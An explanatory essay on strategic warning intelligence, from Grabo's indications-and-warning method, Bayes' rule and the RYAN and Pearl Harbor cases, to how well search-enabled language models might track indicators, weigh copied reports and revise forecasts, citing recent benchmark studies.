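# Strategic warning by search-enabled language models, and how to judge it

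## What strategic warning is and what a search-enabled model would do

Strategic warning means telling decision-makers that a war, an attack or another grave crisis may be coming, in time for them to act. It became a separate branch of intelligence work in the 1940s, when the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and the first crises of the Cold War convinced the US government that its next war might begin without a declaration. In recent years researchers have started to test whether language models that search the web can forecast wars and other political events. Whether such a model could also warn of them is a separate question that depends on what warning consists of.

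Cynthia Grabo, an analyst who worked on strategic warning for the US government for some thirty years, wrote the fullest description of it. She wrote a classified textbook in the early 1970s, and *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is a shortened version for the public.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat that comes early enough to change policy or military readiness. Tactical warning is notice of a specific attack, including who will strike, where, when and how. In the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo reserved "tactical" for the last stage, when the attacking forces are already moving or can't be recalled. A local commander can still react then, but a government has no time left to decide anything.

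Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, explained the difference between tactical and strategic warning with the example of a householder who fears burglars. The householder cannot know which night a burglar will come, but if he learns that the neighbourhood has become a more attractive target, he can put in better locks, lights and an alarm. Davis concluded that some tactical surprise is inevitable, so the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and accurate prediction is only a means to that end.

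Strategic and tactical warning are hard to separate in practice. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, and Grabo asked whether a warning early that afternoon would have been strategic or tactical. She also separated the judgement that an attack is probable from the judgement of how soon it will come. Analysts may be able to reach the first months ahead or only at the last moment, so "strategic" does not simply mean long-range. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, surveyed the definitions used across US intelligence, found that they often contradicted one another, and proposed dropping both terms.

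The distinction between tactical and strategic warning seems worth keeping for language models. Radar operators and front-line units see an attack begin before any web page describes it, so a model that reads the web probably has little to offer in tactical warning. Any use it has would be in strategic warning, which is earlier and vaguer.

### Warning, current reporting and forecasts

Grabo found that the best warning analysis came from going back over weeks and months of material, where an item that had looked dubious on arrival suddenly fitted. She thought one of the most common mistakes about warning was to suppose that it comes from following the news closely. Early indications are usually tenuous or contradictory, and daily reporting leaves such fragments out because its writers need items that are new and make a good story.

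Evidence of a coming attack often does not get better as the attack approaches, although Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, described a widely held belief that it does. The visible preparations may be complete ten days or two weeks beforehand, and few new signs appear after that. A daily bulletin with nothing new to report then gives its readers the impression that the danger has eased.

A probability forecast, such as "There is a 10% chance that A attacks B by 31 March", only attaches a number to an event. Every warning includes a judgement of probability, since nobody can prove in advance what a foreign leader will do, but it must also come in time, reach someone who can act, and be plain enough for that person to understand. Grabo took it as an axiom that no warning exists until the policymaker has it and knows that he has been warned. Wording alone can prevent this. When most of the evidence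 suggests that an adversary has already decided to attack, writing that he *can* attack if he chooses may reassure a busy reader.

Her main illustration is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. US and allied forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October 1950. On 15 November the US interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a conclusion that Grabo reads as substantial warning of a major intervention. It was a good forecast, but nobody halted the allied advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences against an attack in the eleven days before the Chinese offensive came on 26 November. Years later, someone reminded a meeting of intelligence officers that indications analysts had foreseen both the North Korean attack and the Chinese one. A newcomer replied that the analysts could not have done a very good job, because no one had believed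 them.

That remark is unfair to the analysts, and it raises the question of what counts as success. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and the judgement of 15 November seems to fall somewhere in the middle. In much of the literature Proctor reviewed, a warning is successful only if it persuades someone to act. He also cites a looser standard from the US Defense Warning Network's handbook, under which a warning succeeds if it enables a decision, including a decision to do nothing. The looser standard is fairer to a model, which has no control over what its readers do.

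### The indications-and-warning method

US analysts began developing their method for strategic warning during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In about 1948, the intelligence agencies started listing actions that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. The effort was small and informal until North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 led to the creation of an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee. The group was meeting weekly within weeks of the invasion and lasted for twenty-five years, with Grabo as its senior researcher and writer throughout.

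The lists are based on the idea that a state preparing for war must take certain steps first, and that outsiders can see some of them. An indicator is an observable step that an adversary would probably take before an attack and is less likely to take otherwise. Information that the step is under way is an *indication*, which is where the term "indications and warning" comes from.

Analysts start by imagining how the adversary would prepare. They draw on what every army has to do, such as bringing up ammunition and alerting its units, and on the doctrine of the country in question. The best guide is evidence of how that country behaved in a recent crisis that ended in fighting. They then list the steps that someone could observe. The lists grow long because "mobilisation", for example, is too vague to watch for, and a usable list may break it into a dozen separate acts. Early lists also sorted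 the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but most later ones dropped this. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months, whereas all the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

The next stage is collection, which means deciding who could see each step and telling them to look. Grabo said this stage was weak. To collectors abroad, the indicator list was one more document to keep in the safe. They needed to be told exactly what to look for in their own areas and to be relieved of routine requests while they looked.

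As reports come in, the analyst records the status of each indicator. Grabo preferred to keep a chronology, which lists every relevant fact, rumour and anomaly by the date of the event rather than the date of the report. It also includes moves by the analyst's own side that might explain the adversary's. A chronology can show that actions that had seemed unrelated began at about the same time. Grabo considered no other technique as useful, but said few people kept such chronologies because they took so much work.

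Someone then has to judge the indicators as a whole, which is the least mechanical part. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the indicators on a full list, and collectors will see only some of those, so a count of positive indicators means little. Grabo wrote that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She compared indications to courtroom testimony, which still has to convince a jury.

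The last step is to issue the warning in plain words, usually more than once. The Defense Warning Network does this with numbered watch conditions, from 4, an environment in which a crisis could arise, to 1, an imminent crisis. Each step toward 1 means leaders have less room to decide. Waiting for certain evidence does not work, partly because nobody knows what certainty would look like. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College article, describes a planning session at which officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of coming war. After more than ninety minutes, they were still disputing each other's definitions.

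### How a search-enabled model produces an estimate

A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Its training stops at some date, called the training cutoff, and on its own it has no information about anything later. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, with a cutoff of 31 May 2024, though it calls a single date a simplification. A model without search is close to useless for warning, because even if it has learned a good deal about an army's doctrine, it has no information about reservists called up last week. A search-enabled language model retrieves current documents and uses them in its answer.

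Suppose the question is whether state A will attack state B within the next three months. The instructions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) show a typical routine. The model first reads the question and its resolution criteria, the rules that settle what would count as an attack. It then estimates a base rate, how often an event of that kind happens in a given period. If A has attacked B twice in the past fifty years, or 200 quarters, the base rate is 1% per quarter. The rate depends heavily on which cases one counts. If A massed troops on the border in only eight of those quarters, and both attacks came in those eight, the rate for quarters with massed troops is 25%.

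The model then works in a loop, calling one tool at a time, adding what it finds to a list of evidence with a source for each item, and giving a reason whenever it changes its probability. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a common pair of tools. One runs a Google query and returns the top ten results, each with a title, a short summary and, where available, a publication date. The other fetches the text of a chosen page. The model needs both because a search result contains only a small part of the document. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), results from a stored news archive contain at most the first 500 characters of an article. That archive holds some 20 million documents, all in English, so it would be a poor source for a mobilisation notice printed in a provincial newspaper in another language.

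The model submits its probability once the estimate has settled or it runs out of permitted steps. Other systems vary this procedure. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses two stages. The first collects and summarises everything relevant, and the second makes a forecast from that summary without internet access, so it can't look up anything the first stage missed. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) prompts the model for a starting probability and then a separate multiplier on the odds for each independent factor, which lets a reader see how much each factor moved the result.

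Small design choices can matter a lot for warning. The instructions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* keep all probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which is a sensible guard against overconfidence on many questions. But the base rate for A and B is 1%, so the model would report 5% even in the quietest quarter of the half-century, and a reader could not tell a calm period from one in which trouble was starting.

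### Checking the number

One test of such probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns an event a 10% probability on forty occasions, the event should follow about four times. If it follows twelve times, the model's probabilities were too low. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing dangerous quarters from quiet ones, as it would be if it made only forty forecasts, all of 10%, and four attacks followed.

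The Brier score measures both things at once. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a model assigns an attack a probability of 0.8 and the attack comes, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it assigns another event a probability of 0.3 and that event does not happen, the squared difference is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score for the two forecasts is their average, 0.065. Forecasting 0.5 every time always yields 0.25.

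The score gives a forecaster no reason to shade the number. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Rules with this property are known as proper scoring rules. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells the model that it faces one, and that both overconfidence and reflexive hedging will cost it. With very rare events the Brier score has a serious weakness, since it flatters a forecaster who never warns of anything.

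It can still show whether search helps. *AIA Forecaster* compared versions of its system on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. Without any news, the system scored 0.123, where lower is better. With the best search setup, in which the model chose its own queries as it went along, it scored 0.114, about 7% better. The weakest search setup did no better than no search. So whether web access improves an estimate depends on what the model looks for and where.

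### Which steps a model could take over

A language model can easily draft an indicator list, because its training text includes much of the public writing on doctrine and past wars. But Grabo thought the most useful thing about the lists might be what analysts learned by making them, and an analyst who is given a finished list doesn't learn that.

The model is more limited in collection. It can find only what someone has published, and it cannot send a satellite over a railway junction. According to Grabo, even intelligence services are unlikely to detect some of the most important steps just before an attack, or to detect them in time.

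Recording the status of indicators looks like the task best suited to a search-enabled model. Analysts found the chronology too laborious to keep, but a model could update it daily for dozens of countries with little effort. The model would have to extract the date of each event from the text, because search results give the date of publication. If it ran a fresh search every morning, took the top ten results and kept nothing from the day before, it would reproduce the faults of current reporting. Splitting the work among several models risks missing connections between their subjects. In 1962 one group of US analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America, and they largely failed to connect Soviet behaviour over Berlin with the coming deployment of missiles to Cuba. *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026), a design for geopolitical forecasting with early warning among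 its purposes, puts a coordinating layer over specialised expert agents, which is at least aimed at this problem.

The most direct study of AI in this role is *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy 2025), a joint report published that April by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. It draws on recent research and on interviews with officials, academics and people from industry in both countries. The report singles out two uses as the most promising. One is tracking indicators of conflict risk more accurately, with more data and more kinds of it. The other is outlining possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services normally neglect. It compares these to watching the tinder and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when the match will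 strike. Tracking indicators is the recording step of the older method. Outlining outcomes after a shock comes too late to warn of the shock itself, but it may give early notice of what follows, such as a neighbour joining the war.

The report also concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints, but that conclusion applies to the systems of its time. The interviews took place mostly in the autumn of 2024, and the systems under review were largely statistical models that score a country's instability or predict where events will occur. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested ten language models with and without web search, included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which existed at the time of the interviews, and stronger models have appeared since. The two main obstacles that Balakrishnan and colleagues named should persist even as models improve.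 Wars are rare, which leaves little data to learn from, and they often depend on the decision of one person, who may not have made it yet.

The evidence is hardest to interpret for the step of judging the whole, because a model will always produce a probability, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether to trust it. Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted analysts to compare the outputs of such systems as data points, not treat them as finished intelligence. People would then still decide when a number justifies a warning and whom to tell.

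An evaluation of an AI system should first establish whether the system issued a warning at all. By definition, a warning is a dated, explicit statement of a particular threat. It must reach someone able to act, early enough to matter, and in words that person would recognise as a warning. A forecast that nobody saw therefore doesn't count, even if its probability was accurate.

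## Indicators and how much each one proves

How much an indicator proves depends on how much more often it occurs before attacks than at other times. The likelihood ratio measures this as the share of attacks that the indicator precedes, divided by the share of ordinary periods in which it occurs.

A step that precedes every attack is very weak evidence if it is also common in ordinary times. If an army holds manoeuvres before all its attacks and in 95% of ordinary quarters, the ratio is only 1.05. A step that precedes one attack in ten but occurs in only one ordinary quarter in a thousand has a ratio of 100. Someone who lists indicators by imagining an attack will easily think of the manoeuvres but may well omit the rare step.

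### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the probability of an attack in the coming quarter is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. The adversary then calls up reservists, which it has done before 80% of attacks and in 20% of quarters without one. A call-up is four times as likely before an attack, so the odds rise to 4 to 99, and the probability is 4/103, or about 4%. An analyst who remembers only that most attacks followed a call-up would guess far higher.

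Suppose two more indicators appear, each with a ratio of 4, and all three are independent. Independence means that one indicator does not make another more common among quarters before an attack, or among ordinary quarters. The ratios then multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, the odds become 64 to 99, and the probability is 64/163, or about 39%.

If the three items are instead three reports of the same exercise, they are evidence of only one event, and the probability stays at 4%. The same is true of different indicators with a single cause. An exercise may involve calling up reservists, moving tanks by rail and silencing the army's radios. If these always occur together, the tanks and the radio silence add no evidence once the call-up is known.

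Many reports are only partly independent of each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would give him a little more evidence, but less than two that had each sent a reporter. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out such cases exactly for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

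### Why the indicators do not simply add up

Grabo distrusted counts of positive indicators, but in *Warning Intelligence* she recommended Bayes' rule as a discipline for analysts. The rule makes them examine each item separately, both for accuracy and for its bearing on a particular course of action. This keeps them from skipping items they dislike or losing one highly revealing fact among many weak ones. The formula also supports her distrust of counting, since one indicator with a likelihood ratio of 100 outweighs three with ratios of 4 each.

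The formula depends on ratios that nobody knows. If a country has attacked only twice in fifty years, there are too few cases to calculate a figure like "80% of attacks", so the analyst has to estimate it from other countries or from judgement. Errors in these estimates compound, which makes the 39% in the example much less precise than it looks. The final probability would be 84% if the three indicators each occurred in 10% of ordinary quarters instead of 20%, and 7% if they each occurred in 40%.

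The ratio also depends on the circumstances. Grabo pointed out that an alert that looks offensive may be a defensive response to something the analyst's own side has just done, and that analysts can misread military activity if they don't connect it with the political decisions behind it. This seems to be the best reason to consider the indicators as a whole. The analyst can still multiply the ratios, but has to judge how probable each new item is given everything already seen.

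### Exercises, missing indicators and commitment

The usual difficulty is telling preparations for an attack from an exercise, because armies rehearse the steps they would take in a war and can easily call a real deployment an exercise. Once an exercise is under way, the watcher should judge further signs by how often they appear in other exercises, not in quiet months. Suppose field hospitals receive fresh blood in half of the build-ups that end in an attack, but in only 5% of exercises. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and seeing a delivery raises the probability of an attack from 4% to 29%. Trains carrying tanks, which come with almost any large exercise, would leave it at 4%.

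The absence of an indicator is also evidence. If the reservists in the example stay at home, the ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and the probability falls from 1% to 0.25%. This assumes the watcher would certainly have noticed a call-up. If collectors detect only half of all call-ups, they will see nothing before 60% of attacks and in 90% of ordinary quarters, so the probability falls only to 0.67%. For a model that reads the web, an empty search about a railway in a closed country proves very little. "No evidence of mobilisation" could mean that a reporter looked and found none, or that no one wrote anything about it.

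Steps also differ in how hard they are to reverse. A government can easily threaten a neighbour or recall an ambassador, and may be bluffing when it does. Calling up reservists takes people out of their jobs, so a government that does not expect to fight has good reason to avoid it. Such disruptive steps are therefore rarer in ordinary periods, which makes them stronger evidence of a coming attack. Grabo observed that a state needs to take few political steps before an attack and can easily fake them. But she thought a sudden build-up beyond any defensive need suggested that the state probably intended to use force, or at least expected to have to.

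There are exceptions on both sides. The German-Soviet pact of August 1939 was only a signed paper, but almost everyone correctly took it as a sign that war was near. A state may also make expensive preparations just to frighten an opponent. In December 1980 the Soviet Union readied forces to enter Poland but did not send them in.

### RYAN and the Able Archer scare

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, launched a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. It was called RYAN, a Russian acronym for a nuclear missile attack. Much of the evidence about it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and later published the programme's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983 KGB headquarters told the London station to count lit windows and parked cars at government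 buildings outside working hours, watch blood-donor centres, and look for contacts with church leaders and bankers.

Every item on the list described what NATO would do if it had already decided to strike. The instructions seem to have included little about how often the same things happen in ordinary periods. For example, lights also stay on late in a ministry during a budget dispute or while cleaners are working. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for an indicator without knowing how often it appears when no attack is planned.

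The reporting system made this worse. According to Gordievsky, officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming but sent in alarming observations because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Reports from several capitals looked independent, though Moscow's questionnaire had prompted all of them.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Such an exercise deliberately reproduces many of the signs of a real attack. According to Gordievsky, the KGB urgently and mistakenly told its stations on the night of 8 November that US bases had gone on alert. Soviet commanders also readied some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

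Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Andrew and Gordievsky thought the world had come closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. US intelligence analysts concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that conclusion and judged that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without knowing it. Nate Jones, who published many of the documents in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also considers the danger genuine. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that Soviet intelligence knew it was watching an exercise and that RYAN was not yet a working system.

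The evidence for the aircraft alert is stronger than the evidence that anyone in the Politburo expected an attack, and some extra readiness during a large enemy exercise may be ordinary caution. Miles therefore seems more likely to be right about what the leaders believed. RYAN's list of indicators was bad whichever account is right. If Miles is right, the leadership avoided a false alarm because it did not rely on the list.

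### Can models propose good indicators?

A language model could easily repeat RYAN's mistake, since a model told to list the signs of a coming attack will produce a plausible list whether or not the signs are informative. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do better in *CruxBench*. They gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each. For each question, the model had to name a second question that would be settled within a 30-day window and whose answer would shift the odds on the first. A separate model then established the answer and its date, and the score was how much the market price changed around that date.

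In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked the moment at random. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits and the baseline 0.007. On a question at 50%, those scores correspond roughly to moves to 57.5% and 55%. Scores rose closely with general ability, so newer models presumably do better. Market prices are also an imperfect measure of value for warning, because an important step will not move the price if traders already expected it.

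A second problem is that a model's forecasts may not depend on the indicators it names. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts would disagree about, and compared these predictions with the actual disagreements across many forecasts of the same event. For 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted and actual disagreements overlapped less than they would have after a random shuffle. Asked about a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, for example, the model named the company's cash and borrowing capacity, but the forecasts differed over factors such as a standard bankruptcy-risk score. The forecasts came from small models, and for the Metaculus events the model predicting the disagreements saw only the question's text. In the basketball test, however, it had read the same scouting reports as the forecaster.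 The indicators a model lists with its forecast are therefore weak evidence of what produced that forecast.

### Can they code an indicator from the news?

Someone also has to decide from a news report whether a step has happened. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies political event coding, in which a coder follows written rules to record who did what to whom. The rules separate announced, completed and ended acts. A prisoner's hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat when the prisoner announces it, a protest when the prisoner stages it, and yielding when the prisoner ends it after talks. Warning needs the same distinctions because reports that a state will mobilise, has mobilised or has sent its reservists home use many of the same words.

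The test had 1,033 examples in 15 categories, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare categories count as much as common ones. Four small open models averaged 0.457 when they saw only the category names, and 0.633 when they had full definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. An older system built for this task scored 0.824. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing any definition, 21.2% of the codes changed. Reordering a watch officer's list of indicators could therefore switch one of them off.

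*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) compared models' classifications of 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon with those in ACLED, a widely used database of political violence. Four small general-purpose models put 62% to 79% of the events in the right category, while two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict events reached 94% to 97%. Google's Gemma, one of the general-purpose models, labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite error. Stronger models would probably classify events more accurately, but neither study included one.

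### Do they notice that three reports are one?

Grabo warned of "false confirmation", in which information seems to come from independent sources but has a single origin. Copying makes this common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership and syndication. Event databases can multiply reports further. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that GDELT, a database built from world news, creates several rows for each event, so the paper counts distinct web addresses instead. That removes the extra rows, but a wire story on twenty websites still counts twenty times.

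Metales and colleagues then showed four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% with one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording.

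Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting claims entirely when a note identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. This is also wrong, because three copies should count as one report, and the model had accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time. It rejected even true claims, so it apparently took the note as a reason to distrust the story. Filtering out copies beforehand would avoid the problem. However, the text-matching software that Metales and colleagues tried caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

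Some newer models can weigh related reports correctly if someone tells them how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources and described exactly how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as nearly three independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Telling the models to count each source once made the two best ones worse when the reports were independent. News articles rarely come with such a description, so for the strongest models the harder task is probably finding out where a report originated.

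### Do they revise by the right amount?

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a test of how models revise their forecasts. Each of its 1,613 pairs consists of a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a news item that appeared while the question was open. The model estimates the probability before and after seeing the news item, and the test compares the change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. Using the community's forecast as the standard avoids penalising a model for a sensible revision that the outcome later contradicted.

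The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed still when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Picking "up", "down" or "still" at random would give 33%. The best result rose to 49% when Yuan and colleagues asked for the direction alone. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given the whole sequence of news items instead of only the latest one, which is discouraging for using a model to follow a crisis for months.

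These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. The models answered on a ten-point scale, which cannot express a small revision, while even a tiny movement by the crowd counted as a change. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models revise too little. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, objects that Yuan and colleagues never directly compare the size of the models' revisions with the crowd's. The typical gap between the two was about 15 percentage points, but that figure comes from an average of squared gaps, which can't show whether the models moved too little or too much.

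Jhang's own test covered 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and used everyday situations in which one added sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. Thirteen of them moved less when the sentence began "Someone said that", which is reasonable because a rumour of an event is weaker evidence than the event itself. The data don't specify how large the revision should be, so the test can't show whether the models moved far enough.

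In warning, it matters a great deal how far a model revises its estimate in response to each indicator, and studies from other fields give mixed results on how well models do this. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), mild, moderate and strong signs of deterioration raised a patient's predicted risk by 16, 31 and 45 points, and redundant information barely changed it. But the model did not respond equally to worsening and improving signs, and a warning system with that fault might not lower its estimate correctly when a crisis eased. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games and by too little later on.

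Alternatively, the model can estimate only the likelihood ratio of each item and leave the multiplication to a program. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a version that limits double counting by asking the model how probable each new item is given the evidence already on the list. It also hides the running probability from the model, so the current estimate can't influence the next ratio. The ratios can still be wrong, but the method records each one so that people can dispute it.

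A final probability can look right because two errors cancel out, as when a system misses a mobilisation and counts one exercise three times. An evaluation should therefore check the system's reading of each indicator against coded facts, as well as its final probability. Human coders would first record whether and when each step happened, covering exercises and quiet quarters as well as the weeks before attacks. Evaluators could then compare the system's entries with that record, and add or remove one report at a time to see how much the probability changes.

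## Signals, noise and the search for relevant evidence

An analyst can weigh an indicator only after noticing it among everything else that comes in. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the US research institute RAND, studied this problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her book on the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. She worked from congressional hearings, memoirs and interviews. Her book made "signal" and "noise", two terms from communications engineering, standard in the study of surprise. A signal is a piece of information that points to what is going to happen, and noise is information that is irrelevant or points the wrong way.

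### What Washington and Hawaii knew

By 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher. Couriers took the decrypted messages to a few senior officials in Washington and then collected them, because Japan would have changed the cipher if it had found out. Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, who commanded the fleet and the army in Hawaii, were not among those officials.

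On 24 September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The US Army translated the request on 9 October, but nobody sent it to Hawaii. The request looks damning today, but it did not obviously single out Pearl Harbor at the time, because Japanese agents were also reporting on ships at Manila, the Panama Canal and the American west coast.

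The movements of the Japanese fleet were just as hard to interpret. US naval radio analysts lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers in the weeks before the attack. The carriers had also dropped out of the radio traffic earlier that year, and the analysts believed they had stayed in home waters, so the carriers' silence before the attack was weak evidence of anything.

Much of the competing information was true. On 27 November Washington warned its Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese attack within days. The warning named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula (the neck of land that leads to Malaya) and possibly Borneo. Japan struck the first two on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later. A report of troopships heading south was therefore a signal of the attack on Malaya, but noise for anyone worried about Hawaii. Other reports suggested that Japan would advance into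 Siberia, which it never did.

The last signs were tactical. On the morning of the attack an American destroyer sank a small submarine outside the harbour, and at 7:02 radar operators detected a large group of aircraft. The officer on duty took them for American bombers due from California. The first bombs fell less than an hour later.

### Wohlstetter's argument

Wohlstetter's explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

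1. US agencies already held signals of the attack.
2. The signals lay in a much larger mass of noise.
3. They stood out only after the attack, when everyone knew which reports had mattered.
4. More collection alone would therefore not have helped.

She wrote that the United States had enough relevant materials but failed because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*, an edited collection of her and her husband's work). In December 1941, signals that people later called unequivocal were "not merely ambiguous but occasionally inconsistent with such an attack". Some signals were also held in separate agencies, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them.

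Collecting more reports might not help an analyst who can read only a few of them. Suppose she has time to read ten reports out of 1,000, and five of the 1,000 matter. If she picks at random, she has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If collection doubles to 2,000 reports, of which ten matter, her chance is still about 5%. But this assumes that the new reports are no better than the old ones. A single report with a very high likelihood ratio could be worth more than a thousand others.

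### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), argued that the United States had no such report in 1941. He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when Japan again planned a surprise attack in the Pacific and the US fleet was waiting for it. In his view, the main difference was the quality of the intelligence. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* explains that the Americans could read parts of the Japanese naval code JN-25 only after Pearl Harbor, and that the decrypts revealed the Midway plan.

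The codebreakers suspected that "AF", the target named in the Japanese messages, was Midway, and they found a way to test this. At their suggestion, the garrison there radioed in plain English that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of fresh water. Officials in Washington had been arguing about several possible targets, and this one message did more to settle the matter than another month of ordinary traffic would have.

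Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, replied that the two cases are not comparable. By June 1942 the United States had been at war for six months, so officials only had to work out where and when Japan would attack. In 1941 they also had to decide whether Japan would start a war with a much stronger country. Commanders at war are more willing to believe a warning and act on it. *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025), from the naval history site Station Hypo, also stresses that the people who received the Midway estimates understood them and acted effectively. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) gives much of the credit to one intelligence officer, who convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, that he could trust the analysis.

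Betts's objection weakens the comparison, but it does not show that the decisive signals existed in 1941. Some evidence suggests that they did, but that nobody could read them. In the US National Security Agency's series *United States Cryptologic History*, Parker reviewed Japanese naval messages that were sent in the months before the attack but not translated until 1945. He concluded that they clearly signalled the creation of a massive carrier force, with an objective in the Pacific far from Indochina and the Philippines. More codebreakers might therefore have made a real difference. But Parker already knew about the attack when he read the messages, so Wohlstetter's point about hindsight applies to his "clearly" as well.

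Wohlstetter's premise about hindsight holds up best against Levite's objection. The objection even strengthens it, because if the decisive signals were lacking, the reports that look decisive now must look that way only because we know about the attack. Her premise that signals were present holds for a war with Japan, which Washington expected, but is doubtful for an attack on Hawaii. Her conclusion about collection is too strong. Collecting more of the same intelligence would probably have achieved little, but reading the Japanese naval code would have helped more.

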